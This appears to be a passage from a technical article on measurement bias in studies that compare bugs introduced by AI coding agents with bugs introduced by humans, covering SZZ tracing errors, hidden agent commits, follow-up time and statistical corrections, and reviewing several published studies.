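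The missed bugs aren't the reason. Without false alarms, the method would name 3% of human commits and 6% of agent commits, and the ratio would still be 2. False alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which narrows the gap in relative terms:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Humans (true rate 5%) | Agents (true rate 10%) | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 |
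| 0.6 | 0.01 | 3.95% | 6.9% | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 7.85% | 12.7% | 1.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 5.85% | 8.7% | 1.49 |
| 0.68 | 0.056 | 8.7% | 11.8% | 1.36 |

The error rates in the last row are roughly those that the original SZZ's scores on Rosa and colleagues' dataset would imply if 5% of commits introduced bugs.

Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show the same pattern. A test that missed cases equally often in both groups but gave no false positives distorted the result by 3% at most. When the test also gave false positives for 1% of healthy people, the typical distortion was between 8% and 38%.

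If the true rates are equal, equal errors leave the ratio at 1. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) shows with examples that when errors are only roughly equal, it is unsafe to rely on the rule of thumb drawn from the equal-error case, which holds that noisy measurement can only hide a difference and that any difference a study finds must be larger in reality. Suppose the true rates are 6% for agents and 5% for humans, a ratio of 1.2. With a false-alarm rate of 0.03 for both, the observed ratio is 1.10. If the false-alarm rate for agents is 0.04 instead, the observed ratio is 1.26, which overstates the difference.

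Even when the errors are exactly equal for agents and humans, a single study can overstate the difference between them by chance. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) points out that bias describes the average over many repetitions of a study.

### Unequal errors can create a false difference

Now suppose that agents and humans both introduce a bug in 5% of their commits, but the method wrongly names 5% of harmless agent commits and only 3% of harmless human ones. This could happen if agents do more of the renaming and reformatting at which blame stops. The observed rate for humans is still 5.85%, but for agents it is 0.6 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 7.75%. Agents appear to introduce bugs 1.3 times as often as humans, although the true rates are equal.

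Differential error can also reverse a real difference. If agents introduced bugs in only 4% of their commits, their observed rate would be 7.2%. They would look 23% worse than humans even though they were 20% better.

Differences in recall matter less than differences in the false-alarm rate. If recall were 0.4 for agents and 0.6 for humans, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 for both, agents would look 17% safer. When 5% of commits introduce bugs, there are 19 harmless commits for each harmful one, so one percentage point of false-alarm rate changes the observed rate as much as 19 points of recall. To cancel the two extra points of false alarms in the first example, recall for agents would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.22. A researcher who can measure only one error rate separately for agents and humans should therefore choose the false-alarm rate.

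Collecting more commits narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the bias. With 1,000 commits from each group, the 95% confidence interval around the false ratio of 1.3 would run from about 0.95 to 1.84, which includes the true value of 1. With 100,000 from each group, it would run from 1.28 to 1.37, so researchers would find a statistically significant difference where none exists. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths.

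These intervals also assume that commits are independent, but commits in the same project share reviewers, tests and habits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long 644,177 lines from 215 projects lasted before somebody changed them. Treating the lines as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow.

### Agent commits in the human group

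Suppose that the true rates are again 10% for agents and 5% for humans, and that every trace is correct. If 20% of the commits in the human group are unmarked agent commits, that group's bug rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.67. Adding the equal tracing errors from the first example lowers it further, to 1.36.

Medical databases have a similar problem when they miss prescriptions, because people who took a drug end up in the comparison group. *Quantification of missing prescriptions in commercial claims databases* calculates that if a database misses 20% of the people who took a drug, a true ratio of 2 is measured as about 1.7.

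Detectable AI use in the human group has a fairly small effect on comparisons with coding agents. Rahman and colleagues found signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description in 5.5% of their human pull requests (confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%), close to Horikawa and colleagues' 5.0%. If all of these were agents' work, a true agent-to-human ratio of 2 would be measured as between 1.84 and 1.95, though AI use that left no trace could lower it further.

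The same detection method also distorts the comparison more as more developers use agents. Suppose it misses half of all agent commits, and the agents' true bug rate is twice the humans'. In a project where agents make 10% of the commits, about 5% of the "human" group is agents' work, and the ratio appears as 1.9 instead of 2. If agents make half of the commits, a third of the "human" group is agents' work, and the ratio appears as 1.5. A study of several years could therefore report that agents were catching up with humans even though neither group's bug rate had changed.

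These examples assume that unmarked agent commits have the same bug rate as marked ones. If developers leave the signature on work they have reviewed and remove it from work they haven't, the unmarked commits may have a higher rate. For example, the rates might be 6% for marked agent commits, 15% for unmarked ones and 5% for human commits. If unmarked agent commits again made up 20% of the "human" group, that group's rate would be 7%, and marked agent commits would look safer than human ones.

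A researcher can estimate the rate for humans alone by assuming a share *c* of hidden agent commits and a bug rate for them:

human rate = (observed rate of the human group − *c* × rate of hidden agent commits) ÷ (1 − *c*)

In the first example, this gives (6% − 0.2 × 10%) ÷ 0.8 = 5%. Nobody knows the two assumed values, so it is better to try several. In a similar calculation, Rahman and colleagues tried three shares of hidden agent code (2.8%, 5.5% and 8.9%), each with three assumptions about how often people later changed that code.

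### When agents introduced few of the flaws

Studies of vulnerabilities usually start from the flaws instead of the commits, and report what share of them agents introduced. Suppose that agents introduced 50 of 1,000 flaws and humans the other 950. Tracing finds the right commit for 60% of the flaws, and 15% of the wrong traces land on an agent's commit. The result is:

| Who introduced the flaw | Blamed on agents | Blamed on humans | Total |
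|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Humans | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

For three of the 33 flaws in the first row, tracing named the wrong commit, but another agent had written that commit. The study attributes 90 flaws to agents, nearly twice the true number, and humans introduced 57 of those 90. Humans introduced so many flaws overall that even a small share of them, wrongly blamed on agents, can outnumber all the flaws agents introduced.

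The total depends heavily on where the wrong traces land. If only 1% of them landed on agent commits, the study would blame agents for about 34 flaws, fewer than they introduced. In general:

observed share = share of correct traces × true share + share of wrong traces × share of those that land on agents

Here that is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. If 5% of wrong traces landed on agents, the errors would cancel and the total would be exactly 50. But humans would have introduced 19 of those 50 flaws, so a correct total doesn't show that the right flaws were traced to agents.

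More than 5% of wrong traces could easily lead to agents' commits. Tracing often stops at the last commit to change a line, and agents made a larger share of recent commits than of the older ones in which many flaws began.

Better tracing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simple agent built by Risse and Böhme traced 87% of recent Linux fixes correctly. If a study traced the 1,000 flaws at that rate, and 15% of the wrong traces still pointed to coding agents, it would attribute 63 flaws to coding agents, including about 19 that humans had introduced.

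### Young code has had less time to fail

Tracing can find a bug only after somebody has fixed it. Suppose that agents and humans each introduce a bug in 10% of their commits, and that every year projects find and fix half of the bugs that remain. They will have fixed 29% of the bugs after six months and 87.5% after three years. If the agent commits are six months old and the human commits are three years old, a study with perfect tracing will find bugs in 2.9% of the agent commits and 8.75% of the human commits. Agents will appear to introduce bugs about a third as often as humans, only because their code is newer.

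*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) describes this problem in 19 Apache projects. One file in BookKeeper looked free of bugs in the project's seventh and eighth releases, until somebody found a bug in it after the eleventh. Better tracing would not have helped, because every labeling method starts from fixed bugs. When Falessi and colleagues removed the files that seemed clean in the latest release from their training data, the recall of their prediction programs improved by about 30%. Removing several more releases made the predictions worse, because too little data remained.

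Discarding the newest commits works poorly in a study of agents because it removes much of the agents' work. The simplest alternative is to compare commits at the same age. If the study counts only bugs that projects fixed within six months of the commit, both groups in the example have a rate of 2.9%. But this omits bugs that take longer to surface, as security flaws often do. If agents' mistakes were harder to notice than humans', the comparison would favor agents.

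Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes better use of the data. *Will It Survive?* (2026) applies it to lines of code, following each line from the day the project merged it until somebody changes it. Lines still unchanged when the study ends count as unchanged up to that date, with no assumption about what happens later. A study of bugs could do the same with the time from a commit to the discovery of its bug.

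The agent and human commits should also come from the same months. If projects adopt better tools for finding bugs in 2026, they will find bugs in that year's commits sooner than they did in commits from 2023. This would make agents look worse, whereas the difference in the commits' age usually makes them look better.

One drawback of requiring a long follow-up is that it changes which commits a study includes. Across projects, Rahman and colleagues first found that people changed lines from the agent Devin at 0.90 times the rate of human lines. When they kept only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up, the figure rose to 1.70. The rise came from the pull requests this rule excluded, not from the longer follow-up. The rule removed 62% of Devin's lines, including one pull request that contained 42% of Devin's lines and that people had rarely changed. When Rahman and colleagues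 excluded the same pull requests but followed the rest for only 150 days, the figure was almost the same, 1.72.

Agents' share of flaws can also be low because their code is newer. If agents introduced 5% of the flaws that projects fixed this year but wrote only 2% of the code old enough to have contained them, they introduced flaws at 2.5 times the rate expected from their share of that code.

### Calculating the true share

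If a researcher knows how often tracing blames agents for each group's flaws, it is possible to calculate backwards from the observed share to the true one. In the example with 1,000 flaws, tracing blamed agents for 33 of the 50 flaws they had introduced (0.66) and for 57 of the 950 that humans had introduced (0.06). The observed share is therefore:

observed share = 0.66 × true share + 0.06 × (1 − true share)

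Solving this for the true share gives the general correction:

true share = (observed share − share of human flaws blamed on agents) ÷ (share of agent flaws blamed on agents − share of human flaws blamed on agents)

With the numbers from the example, the correction gives (0.09 − 0.06) ÷ (0.66 − 0.06) = 0.05, the correct 5%. The result is very sensitive to the share of human flaws blamed on agents. Estimating that share at 0.08 instead of 0.06 would give 1.7%, and estimating it at 0.04 would give 8.1%.

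Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The test's error rates came from another study, in which it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey was compatible with anything from no infections to about 10%. About four fifths of the variance came from testing only 32 uninfected people. If one more of them had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have fallen below zero.

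The correction also becomes unstable if tracing attributes human flaws to agents almost as often as it attributes agents' own flaws to them, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers use the formula to correct language models' judgments. This is relevant to tracing studies that use a language model to identify the commit that introduced a bug.

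For bug rates per commit, the formula is the same:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The correction needs separate error rates for agents and humans. In the example where both groups had a true rate of 5%, correcting each group with its own error rates gives 5% for both. Using the human error rates for agents too would give agents a rate of (7.75% − 3%) ÷ (0.6 − 0.03) = 8.3%. The false ratio between agents and humans would then be 1.7, compared with 1.3 without any correction.

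Corrections of this kind are rare. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used machine learning to classify texts. In 85% of them, the researchers reported measures such as precision or recall, but in only one did they use a method to correct for the errors.

### Checking a sample from each group

To find the error rates, a researcher has to establish the true answer for a sample of cases, called a validation sample, using a more reliable method. For tracing, that method could be exploit replay, a developer's own statement or a careful reading of the code. The checkers should not see who wrote each commit, because this could influence their judgement.

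Agents and humans need separate samples. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* gives an example using data on sudden infant death, where researchers compared interview answers with a more accurate measure. In one group, the interviews detected 63% of true cases of exposure and had a false-alarm rate of 13%. In the other group, the figures were 57% and 7%. A single combined sample would have given about 60% and 10% for everyone and hidden the difference.

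According to *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020), the error rates that researchers can estimate depend on how they draw the sample. A random sample of all commits could in principle give both recall and the false-alarm rate, but few of those commits would have introduced bugs. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes the same problem with diseases. If 2% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 500 will include only about ten who have it. Even if a program finds nine of the ten, its true recall could be as low as 60%. Researchers can address this by checking a larger share of the cases that the program flagged.

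In the example with 1,000 flaws, a researcher could check all 90 that were traced to agents and a random 200 of the other 910. Suppose agents turn out to have introduced 33 of the 90 and four of the 200. Scaling the four up from 200 to 910 gives about 18, so the estimated total is 51 flaws introduced by agents, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 79.

The Rogan-Gladen correction would give a wider interval here than the direct method. With error rates estimated from 50 agent flaws and 200 human flaws, its 95% interval for the true share would run from about −1% to 11%. But the direct method works only for the study in which the researcher did the checking, because it relies on precision, which varies with the number of flaws agents introduced.

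Checking a sample of the commits that tracing identified helps correct bug rates per commit. In the example with the false ratio of 1.3, about 39% of the identified agent commits and 51% of the identified human commits really introduced the bug. Multiplying each group's observed bug rate by its percentage gives 3.0% for both groups, which removes the false difference. The 95% interval for the corrected ratio would run from about 0.80 to 1.25 if the researcher checked 200 identified commits from each group, and from 0.91 to 1.10 with 1,000 from each. These intervals are best cases because they leave out the sampling error in the observed rates and assume that commits are independent.

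This check can't show whether recall is the same for both groups, because it includes none of the commits that tracing missed. Measuring recall requires bugs whose origin is already known, such as Linux fixes with reliable "Fixes:" tags. About 90 such bugs from each group are enough to estimate a recall of 0.6 to within ten percentage points.

This checking takes a lot of work, but *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) recommends spending a substantial part of a study's resources on it, even if the main study has to be smaller. The final confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the error rates. Several common methods leave it out because they treat the error rates as known, and Rogan and Gladen's own interval is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.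 Edwards and colleagues suggest the bootstrap as one alternative, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of both the main data and the validation data.

### Trying a range of error rates

If no validation sample is available, a researcher can still calculate the result for a range of plausible error rates. Lash and colleagues recommend presenting these as a grid. For the study that blamed agents for 9% of the flaws, the estimated true share would be:

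| Share of human flaws blamed on agents | 50% of agent flaws blamed on agents | 66% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| 6% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 8% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because tracing would then have blamed agents for at least 10% of the flaws even if they had introduced none. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving out such combinations, but Lash and colleagues note that impossible results may reveal poor assumptions or unrecognized problems in the data.

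*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* applies this approach to the records of Ignaz Semmelweis, a 19th-century doctor who studied deaths from childbed fever. The death rate fell by 8.0 percentage points between two periods, but the records counted all deaths, including some from other causes. The result changed markedly only if the share of misclassified deaths differed between the periods, in which case the corrected change ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. A study of agents should likewise include combinations in which the errors for agents and humans differ.

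Another approach is to calculate how large an error would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose a study flags 7.75% of agent commits and 5.85% of human commits as bug-introducing. If the tracing method detects 60% of the bug-introducing commits in both groups and has a false-alarm rate of 3% for humans, a false-alarm rate of 5% for agents would explain the whole difference. Readers can then judge whether that rate is plausible. Lash and colleagues caution that this approach works well for only one source of error at a time, because many combinations of errors could explain the same result.

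### All the errors in one study

Suppose 10% of agent commits and 5% of human commits introduce a bug. The agent commits are six months old and the human ones three years old, and projects fix half of the remaining bugs each year. Tracing finds 60% of the commits behind the bugs fixed by the end of the study. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other agent commits and 3% of the other human ones. Of the commits in the "human" group, 20% are actually unmarked agent commits just like the marked ones.

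| What the study includes | Agents | Humans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs, with perfect tracing and labels | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Only bugs fixed so far | 2.9% | 4.4% | 0.67 |
| Tracing errors as well | 6.6% | 5.5% | 1.20 |
| Unmarked agent commits as well | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.16 |

The study reports that agents introduce 16% more bugs than humans, which sounds plausible, but the true figure is 100% more. Correcting only one of the errors could make the result less accurate. With perfect tracing and labels, for example, the study would report that agents introduce a third fewer bugs.

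Lash and colleagues advise correcting errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Here, the researcher would first remove the unmarked agent commits from the human rate, then correct both rates for tracing errors, and finally allow for bugs not yet found. If the error rates used are exactly right, this recovers the true rates of 10% and 5%.

Small mistakes in those error rates have a large effect on the corrected ratio. If the researcher put the false-alarm rate for agents at 5.5% instead of 5%, the ratio would be 1.4, and at 4.5% it would be 2.6. To measure that rate to within half a percentage point, the researcher would need to check about 7,300 harmless agent commits.

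## Studies that compare agents with humans

Published comparisons of agents and humans conflict, and their results depend largely on the method. Researchers who traced bugs backwards, with SZZ or a rough substitute, found that agents introduced about as many bugs as humans, or fewer. Agents' work needed fixing more often in studies where researchers followed pull requests forward and looked for later fixes. Other researchers avoided tracing by running automatic checks on the code just before and after each agent commit, but most had no human code for comparison.

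### SZZ on matched pull requests

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, by Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, draws on 489 popular Python projects. The researchers divided the time between an agent's first and last pull request in a project, up to November 2025, into four equal "quarters". Within each quarter, they randomly picked equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, 2,275 of each in total. They treated a commit as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "crash" or "resolve". They traced the fixes back to bug-introducing commits with the version of SZZ in PyDriller, a library for analyzing Git histories, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one such commit.

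In every quarter, the share was lower for agents than for humans. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, and the effect size (Cramér's V) runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

| Quarter | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 |

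Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that agents' rates are comparable to humans' and often lower, with negligible effect sizes. The difference is statistically significant only in the fourth quarter, and with four tests there is about an 8% chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck. But agents had the lower rate in all four quarters, and combining the differences into a single test gives a p-value of about 0.005 if the pull requests are independent. Many come from the same projects, so they aren't fully independent and the true p-value is higher. Still, luck is probably not the main reason that agents scored better. The remaining explanations are measurement error, the choice of tasks, and better code.

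The agents' rate fell between the second and third quarters (p = 0.001). Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned to handle agents' work or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find bugs in later pull requests, since the study has no fixed follow-up period. The shorter time doesn't affect the comparison with humans much, because both groups' pull requests come from the same quarters.

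The tracing was inaccurate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 for PyDriller's SZZ, but both figures come from Rosa and colleagues' tests on human code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had no reference answers to check the tracing against in their own projects. If it erred equally for agents and humans, the errors would have shrunk a real difference between them but not reversed it.

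A bigger concern is that the researchers did not match agents' and humans' pull requests by task. Agents in this dataset worked most often on documentation, dependencies (the outside libraries a project uses) and tests. Suppose that changes of this kind almost never introduce a bug, and that they make up 40% of agents' pull requests but 20% of humans'. Suppose also that 20% of agents' other pull requests introduce a bug, compared with 16% of humans'. Agents would then have a slightly lower overall rate than humans, about 12% compared with 12.8%, even though they are 25% more likely to introduce a bug on the other work.

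The sample also contains only code that projects accepted. They merged 77% of the agents' pull requests in the dataset and about 85% of the humans'. If reviewers rejected the worst of the agents' work, the result reflects their screening as well as the quality of the agents' code. It also reflects Codex more than the other agents, because Codex opened three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in the dataset.

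### Who touched the file last

In their census of agent commits, Khosravani and Mockus also compared three agents with the humans who worked on the same projects. They report how many commits had messages with bug-fix keywords, how many commits somebody later reverted (undid), and a figure they call the "SZZ ratio":

| Agent | Fix keywords, agent | Fix keywords, humans | Reverted, agent | Reverted, humans | SZZ ratio |
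|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 41.8% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 48.2% | 35.9% | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 37.6% | 30.0% | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

To calculate the SZZ ratio, Khosravani and Mockus took each bug fix by a human, looked up the previous commit to the same file, and checked whether an agent had made it. Despite the ratio's name, this method doesn't trace faulty lines. They divided the agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits but only 10% of the commits that came just before a human fix, the ratio is 0.33. A value below 1 is supposed to suggest that the agent introduces fewer bugs than expected from its share of commits.

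In the original museum example, Chloe was the last person to change the file before Dana's repair, when she made entry free for small children. The SZZ ratio would count Chloe, but blame on the repaired line correctly leads to Ben.

The ratio can also fall below 1 when agents and humans introduce bugs at the same rate per commit, because it leaves out every bug that an agent fixed. Suppose that agents make 20% of a project's commits and introduce 20 of its 100 bugs. Agents fix 70% of the bugs that agents introduced and 10% of those that humans introduced. Humans then fix six of the agents' bugs and 72 of their own, so agents introduced 7.7% of the bugs that humans fix. Even if the previous commit to the file were always the one that introduced the bug, dividing 7.7% by the agents' 20% share of commits would give a ratio of 0.38, which is in the range that Khosravani and Mockus report. If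 agents fixed only 40% of their own bugs, the ratio would be 0.71.

Working habits shift the ratio in the same direction. A programmer often commits to the same file several times in one afternoon, so the commit before a human's fix was probably also made by a human.

Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with ordinary blame on 357 pairs, each consisting of a human-written fix and a file it changed. The two methods agreed on whether an agent or a human was responsible in 99% of cases. But blame attributed only 1.1% of the cases to agents, so labeling every case "human" would also have matched blame 99% of the time. The comparison shows that the shortcut rarely attributes a bug to an agent when blame does not, but the sample had only about four bugs from agents, too few to measure how well the shortcut finds them.

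The archive was also missing between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the previous commit it showed was often not the true one. Khosravani and Mockus call the SZZ ratio their weakest evidence. More data of this kind wouldn't help much, since the data already cover more than 60 million fixes.

Agents used words like "fix" 1.26 to 1.34 times as often as humans in the same projects, so keyword searches for fixes may be biased against agents. The classifier had 0.91 precision and 0.82 recall on a sample of 288 commits, but those figures don't show whether it works equally well on agents' long messages and humans' short ones.

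Agents' pull requests do not show this excess of fixes. In the AIDev dataset, 24.1% of them were fixes, compared with 26.9% of humans'. Khosravani and Mockus's explanation is that people use agents that commit directly, such as Claude Code, more for maintenance, and agents that mostly open pull requests, such as Codex, more for building features.

The share of fix commits rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. This could mean that the agent introduced more bugs, repaired more old ones, or just used the word "fix" more often in its commit messages.

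The revert rates don't depend on tracing a bug's origin, but they differ by agent. Projects reverted commits by Claude Code and Aider less often than commits by humans, and commits by OpenHands more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands' rate is higher because people use it more in new, experimental projects. Revert rates also leave out most bugs, because programmers usually correct the faulty lines and keep the rest of the commit.

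### When a method never blames a fix

*We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, an unsigned post that the user swatiahuja1 submitted to Hacker News, describes an SZZ analysis of 112,382 commits in 28 public projects. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that an agent's commit introduces a bug with the odds for a human's. The odds are the probability that a commit introduces a bug divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analysis adjusts for the project, the number of lines added and deleted, and the number of files changed.

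The odds ratio was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.76) for agents that a developer steers, such as Claude Code, and 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95) for nearly autonomous agents, such as Devin. The second result looks odd, because the estimate from an ordinary model of this kind is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints, which would be 0.64 here.

The post also covers an error that favors agents. The basic version of SZZ it describes never counts a fix commit as bug-introducing, even though fixes often break something else. Agents' commits were more often fixes, so this rule exempted a larger share of them. Suppose that 10% of commits introduce a bug, regardless of who made them or whether they are fixes. With the keyword shares that Khosravani and Mockus found for Claude Code and humans, this version of SZZ would label 4.5% of agent commits and 5.8% of human commits as bug-introducing.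 The odds ratio would be 0.76 instead of 1.

That could explain much, but not all, of the reported advantage. The analysts tested for this error by repeating every result with a stricter variant. The post has no named author accountable for the figures, so it is more useful for this warning than as evidence about agents.

### Following pull requests for 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did not trace bugs backwards. They started from merged pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub and looked for later pull requests that repaired them. A later pull request was a possible fix if it met three conditions:

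- The project merged it within 30 days of the original.
- The AIDev dataset labeled it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files, not counting files such as change logs that nearly every pull request touches.

Sharing a file is weak evidence that the later pull request fixed a problem introduced by the earlier one, so two of the researchers read 50 of these pairs to judge whether it had. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked a new sample from each group. In each sample, 27 of the 30 pairs that the model had accepted as fixes were correct.

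The comparison covers the same period for agents and humans. The odds ratios compare the two groups within the same project:

| | Agents | Humans | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 | – |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% | 1.41 (1.19–1.68) |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% | 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |

This design has advantages over SZZ. It can detect a fix that only adds lines, it doesn't blame a harmless cleanup for an older bug, and it follows everyone's code for the same 30 days. But 30 days is too short to catch many security flaws.

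Agents' pull requests also tend to get less scrutiny before a project merges them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If reviewers catch a larger share of humans' mistakes, humans correct more of them before the merge, and those mistakes need no follow-up fix. Agents' code would then need more repairs after the merge even if the first drafts were equally good. Those repairs are still extra work for the project, but reviewing agents' code more closely would be part of the remedy.

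The agent-human comparison doesn't adjust for task or size. In a separate analysis of agents' pull requests, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, when both were in the same project and changed the same number of files.

The most serious problem may be that the researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their own agent and human groups. They couldn't find a human's fix outside the human group, which is probably a small sample of what people contributed. It contains 5,044 merged pull requests from half a year, or fewer than six per project if it covers the same 891 projects as the agent group. By comparison, the 489 projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied had about 430 closed pull requests each from humans and ordinary bots within a year.

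If a study includes a larger share of the fixes written by agents than of those written by humans, agents would look worse, because humans write most of the fixes for humans' code. Suppose that 5% of pull requests in both groups need a fix, and that agents write half of the fixes for agents' pull requests and a tenth of the fixes for humans'. If the study includes every fix by an agent but only one in five by a human, it will find fixes for 3.0% of the agents' pull requests and 1.4% of the humans'. Agents' pull requests would appear to need fixes about twice as often, although the true rates are equal. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same rules to both groups, but that doesn't correct for including a larger share of agents' fixes than of humans'.

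The same gap affects the finding about who does the repairs. For agents' pull requests, the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes and humans opened 27.4%. If many human fixes are missing, the agents' true share is lower, but it is probably still large enough to distort a measure like the SZZ ratio, which counts only human fixes.

*Will It Survive?* follows lines of code instead of pull requests, and its results are more favorable to agents. In 201 projects from AIDev, agents' lines changed at 0.84 times the rate of humans' lines. Corrections made up 26.3% of the changes to agents' lines, compared with 23.0% for humans' lines. Multiplying 0.84 by the ratio of those percentages suggests that agents' lines were corrected at about 0.96 times the rate of humans' lines, which is practically the same. This result may not be stable, because such ratios depend heavily on which pull requests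 a study includes, as Rahman and colleagues found for Devin.

### Checking the code before and after each commit

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and report patterns that are often mistakes. Comparing their reports from just before and just after a commit shows which problems are new, so researchers don't have to wait for a fix and trace it back.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used tools to check files for problems before and after 302,579 commits with signatures from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They counted a problem as new if the tools reported it only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

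Most of the 484,366 problems that Liu and colleagues found (89.3%) were "code smells" rather than bugs. Code smells, such as an unused variable, make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily cause a failure. Another 4.7% were possible security problems, and 6.0% were correctness problems, which can make a program fail. Only 1,650 commits, or 0.5%, introduced a correctness problem. Two of the researchers examined 99 reported problems of all kinds and found that 85 were real.

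The most common correctness problem was a name that the code used but never defined. In Intel's `librealsense`, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, so the program stopped with an error. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. SZZ would have had trouble with a fix like this because the fix adds missing code, whereas the before-and-after check directly identifies the commit that introduced the error.

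Static analysis misses mistakes that depend on what the program is supposed to do. Ben's line in the museum example, `if age>65:`, is valid Python, but the museum wanted to include visitors aged exactly 65. No general-purpose tool can detect that mismatch.

Moved code can cause errors in this method too. Liu and colleagues compared versions file by file, so if an agent moves a human's faulty line into another file, the tools will report the fault as new there.

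Without a human group, it is hard to tell whether 7.5% or 14.8% is high. Liu and colleagues left humans out because developers may use AI without leaving a trace, and they feared that an unreliable comparison would bias the results. The worry is reasonable, but a rough comparison would have been more informative than none, because hidden agent work in the human group usually only makes the difference between the groups look smaller.

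Another of their results is hard to interpret without a human group for comparison. Agents' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Human commits might well do the same, since most projects grow and new code brings new problems.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used the tool SonarQube to run a similar check on 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs. About one in six introduced a new problem. Cursor averaged 8.3 problems per pull request and Codex averaged 0.5, but a single pull request accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 problems. When the researchers divided the number of problems by the number of changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. This study had no human group either.

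*Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* (Knowles, 2025) reports that CodeRabbit compared 320 pull requests with an AI co-author and 150 by humans alone, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the result. Its count also included issues such as poor readability, along with logic and security problems, so 1.7 is not a ratio of bugs.

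### Follow-up, size, task and validation

Three of the studies with named authors count bugs or fixes in both groups:

| | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Khosravani and Mockus | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts against an agent | SZZ traces a later fix to its pull request | It made the last change to a file before a human's fix | A later pull request repairs its work |
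| Result for agents | Similar or better | Better | Worse |
| Follow-up | No fixed period, but the same quarters for both groups | No fixed period, and many later commits missing | 30 days for both groups |
| Change size | Similar number of lines overall | Not adjusted | Not adjusted |
| Task type | Not matched | Not matched | Not matched |
| Check on the results | None on its own projects | 357 pairs compared with blame | 50 pairs from each group, read by a person |

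None of the three studies matches agents and humans by task, although task is probably the most important difference between the groups after size. People choose which work to give to an agent, so agents will look careful if they get easy work and may look careless if they get tedious changes across many files.

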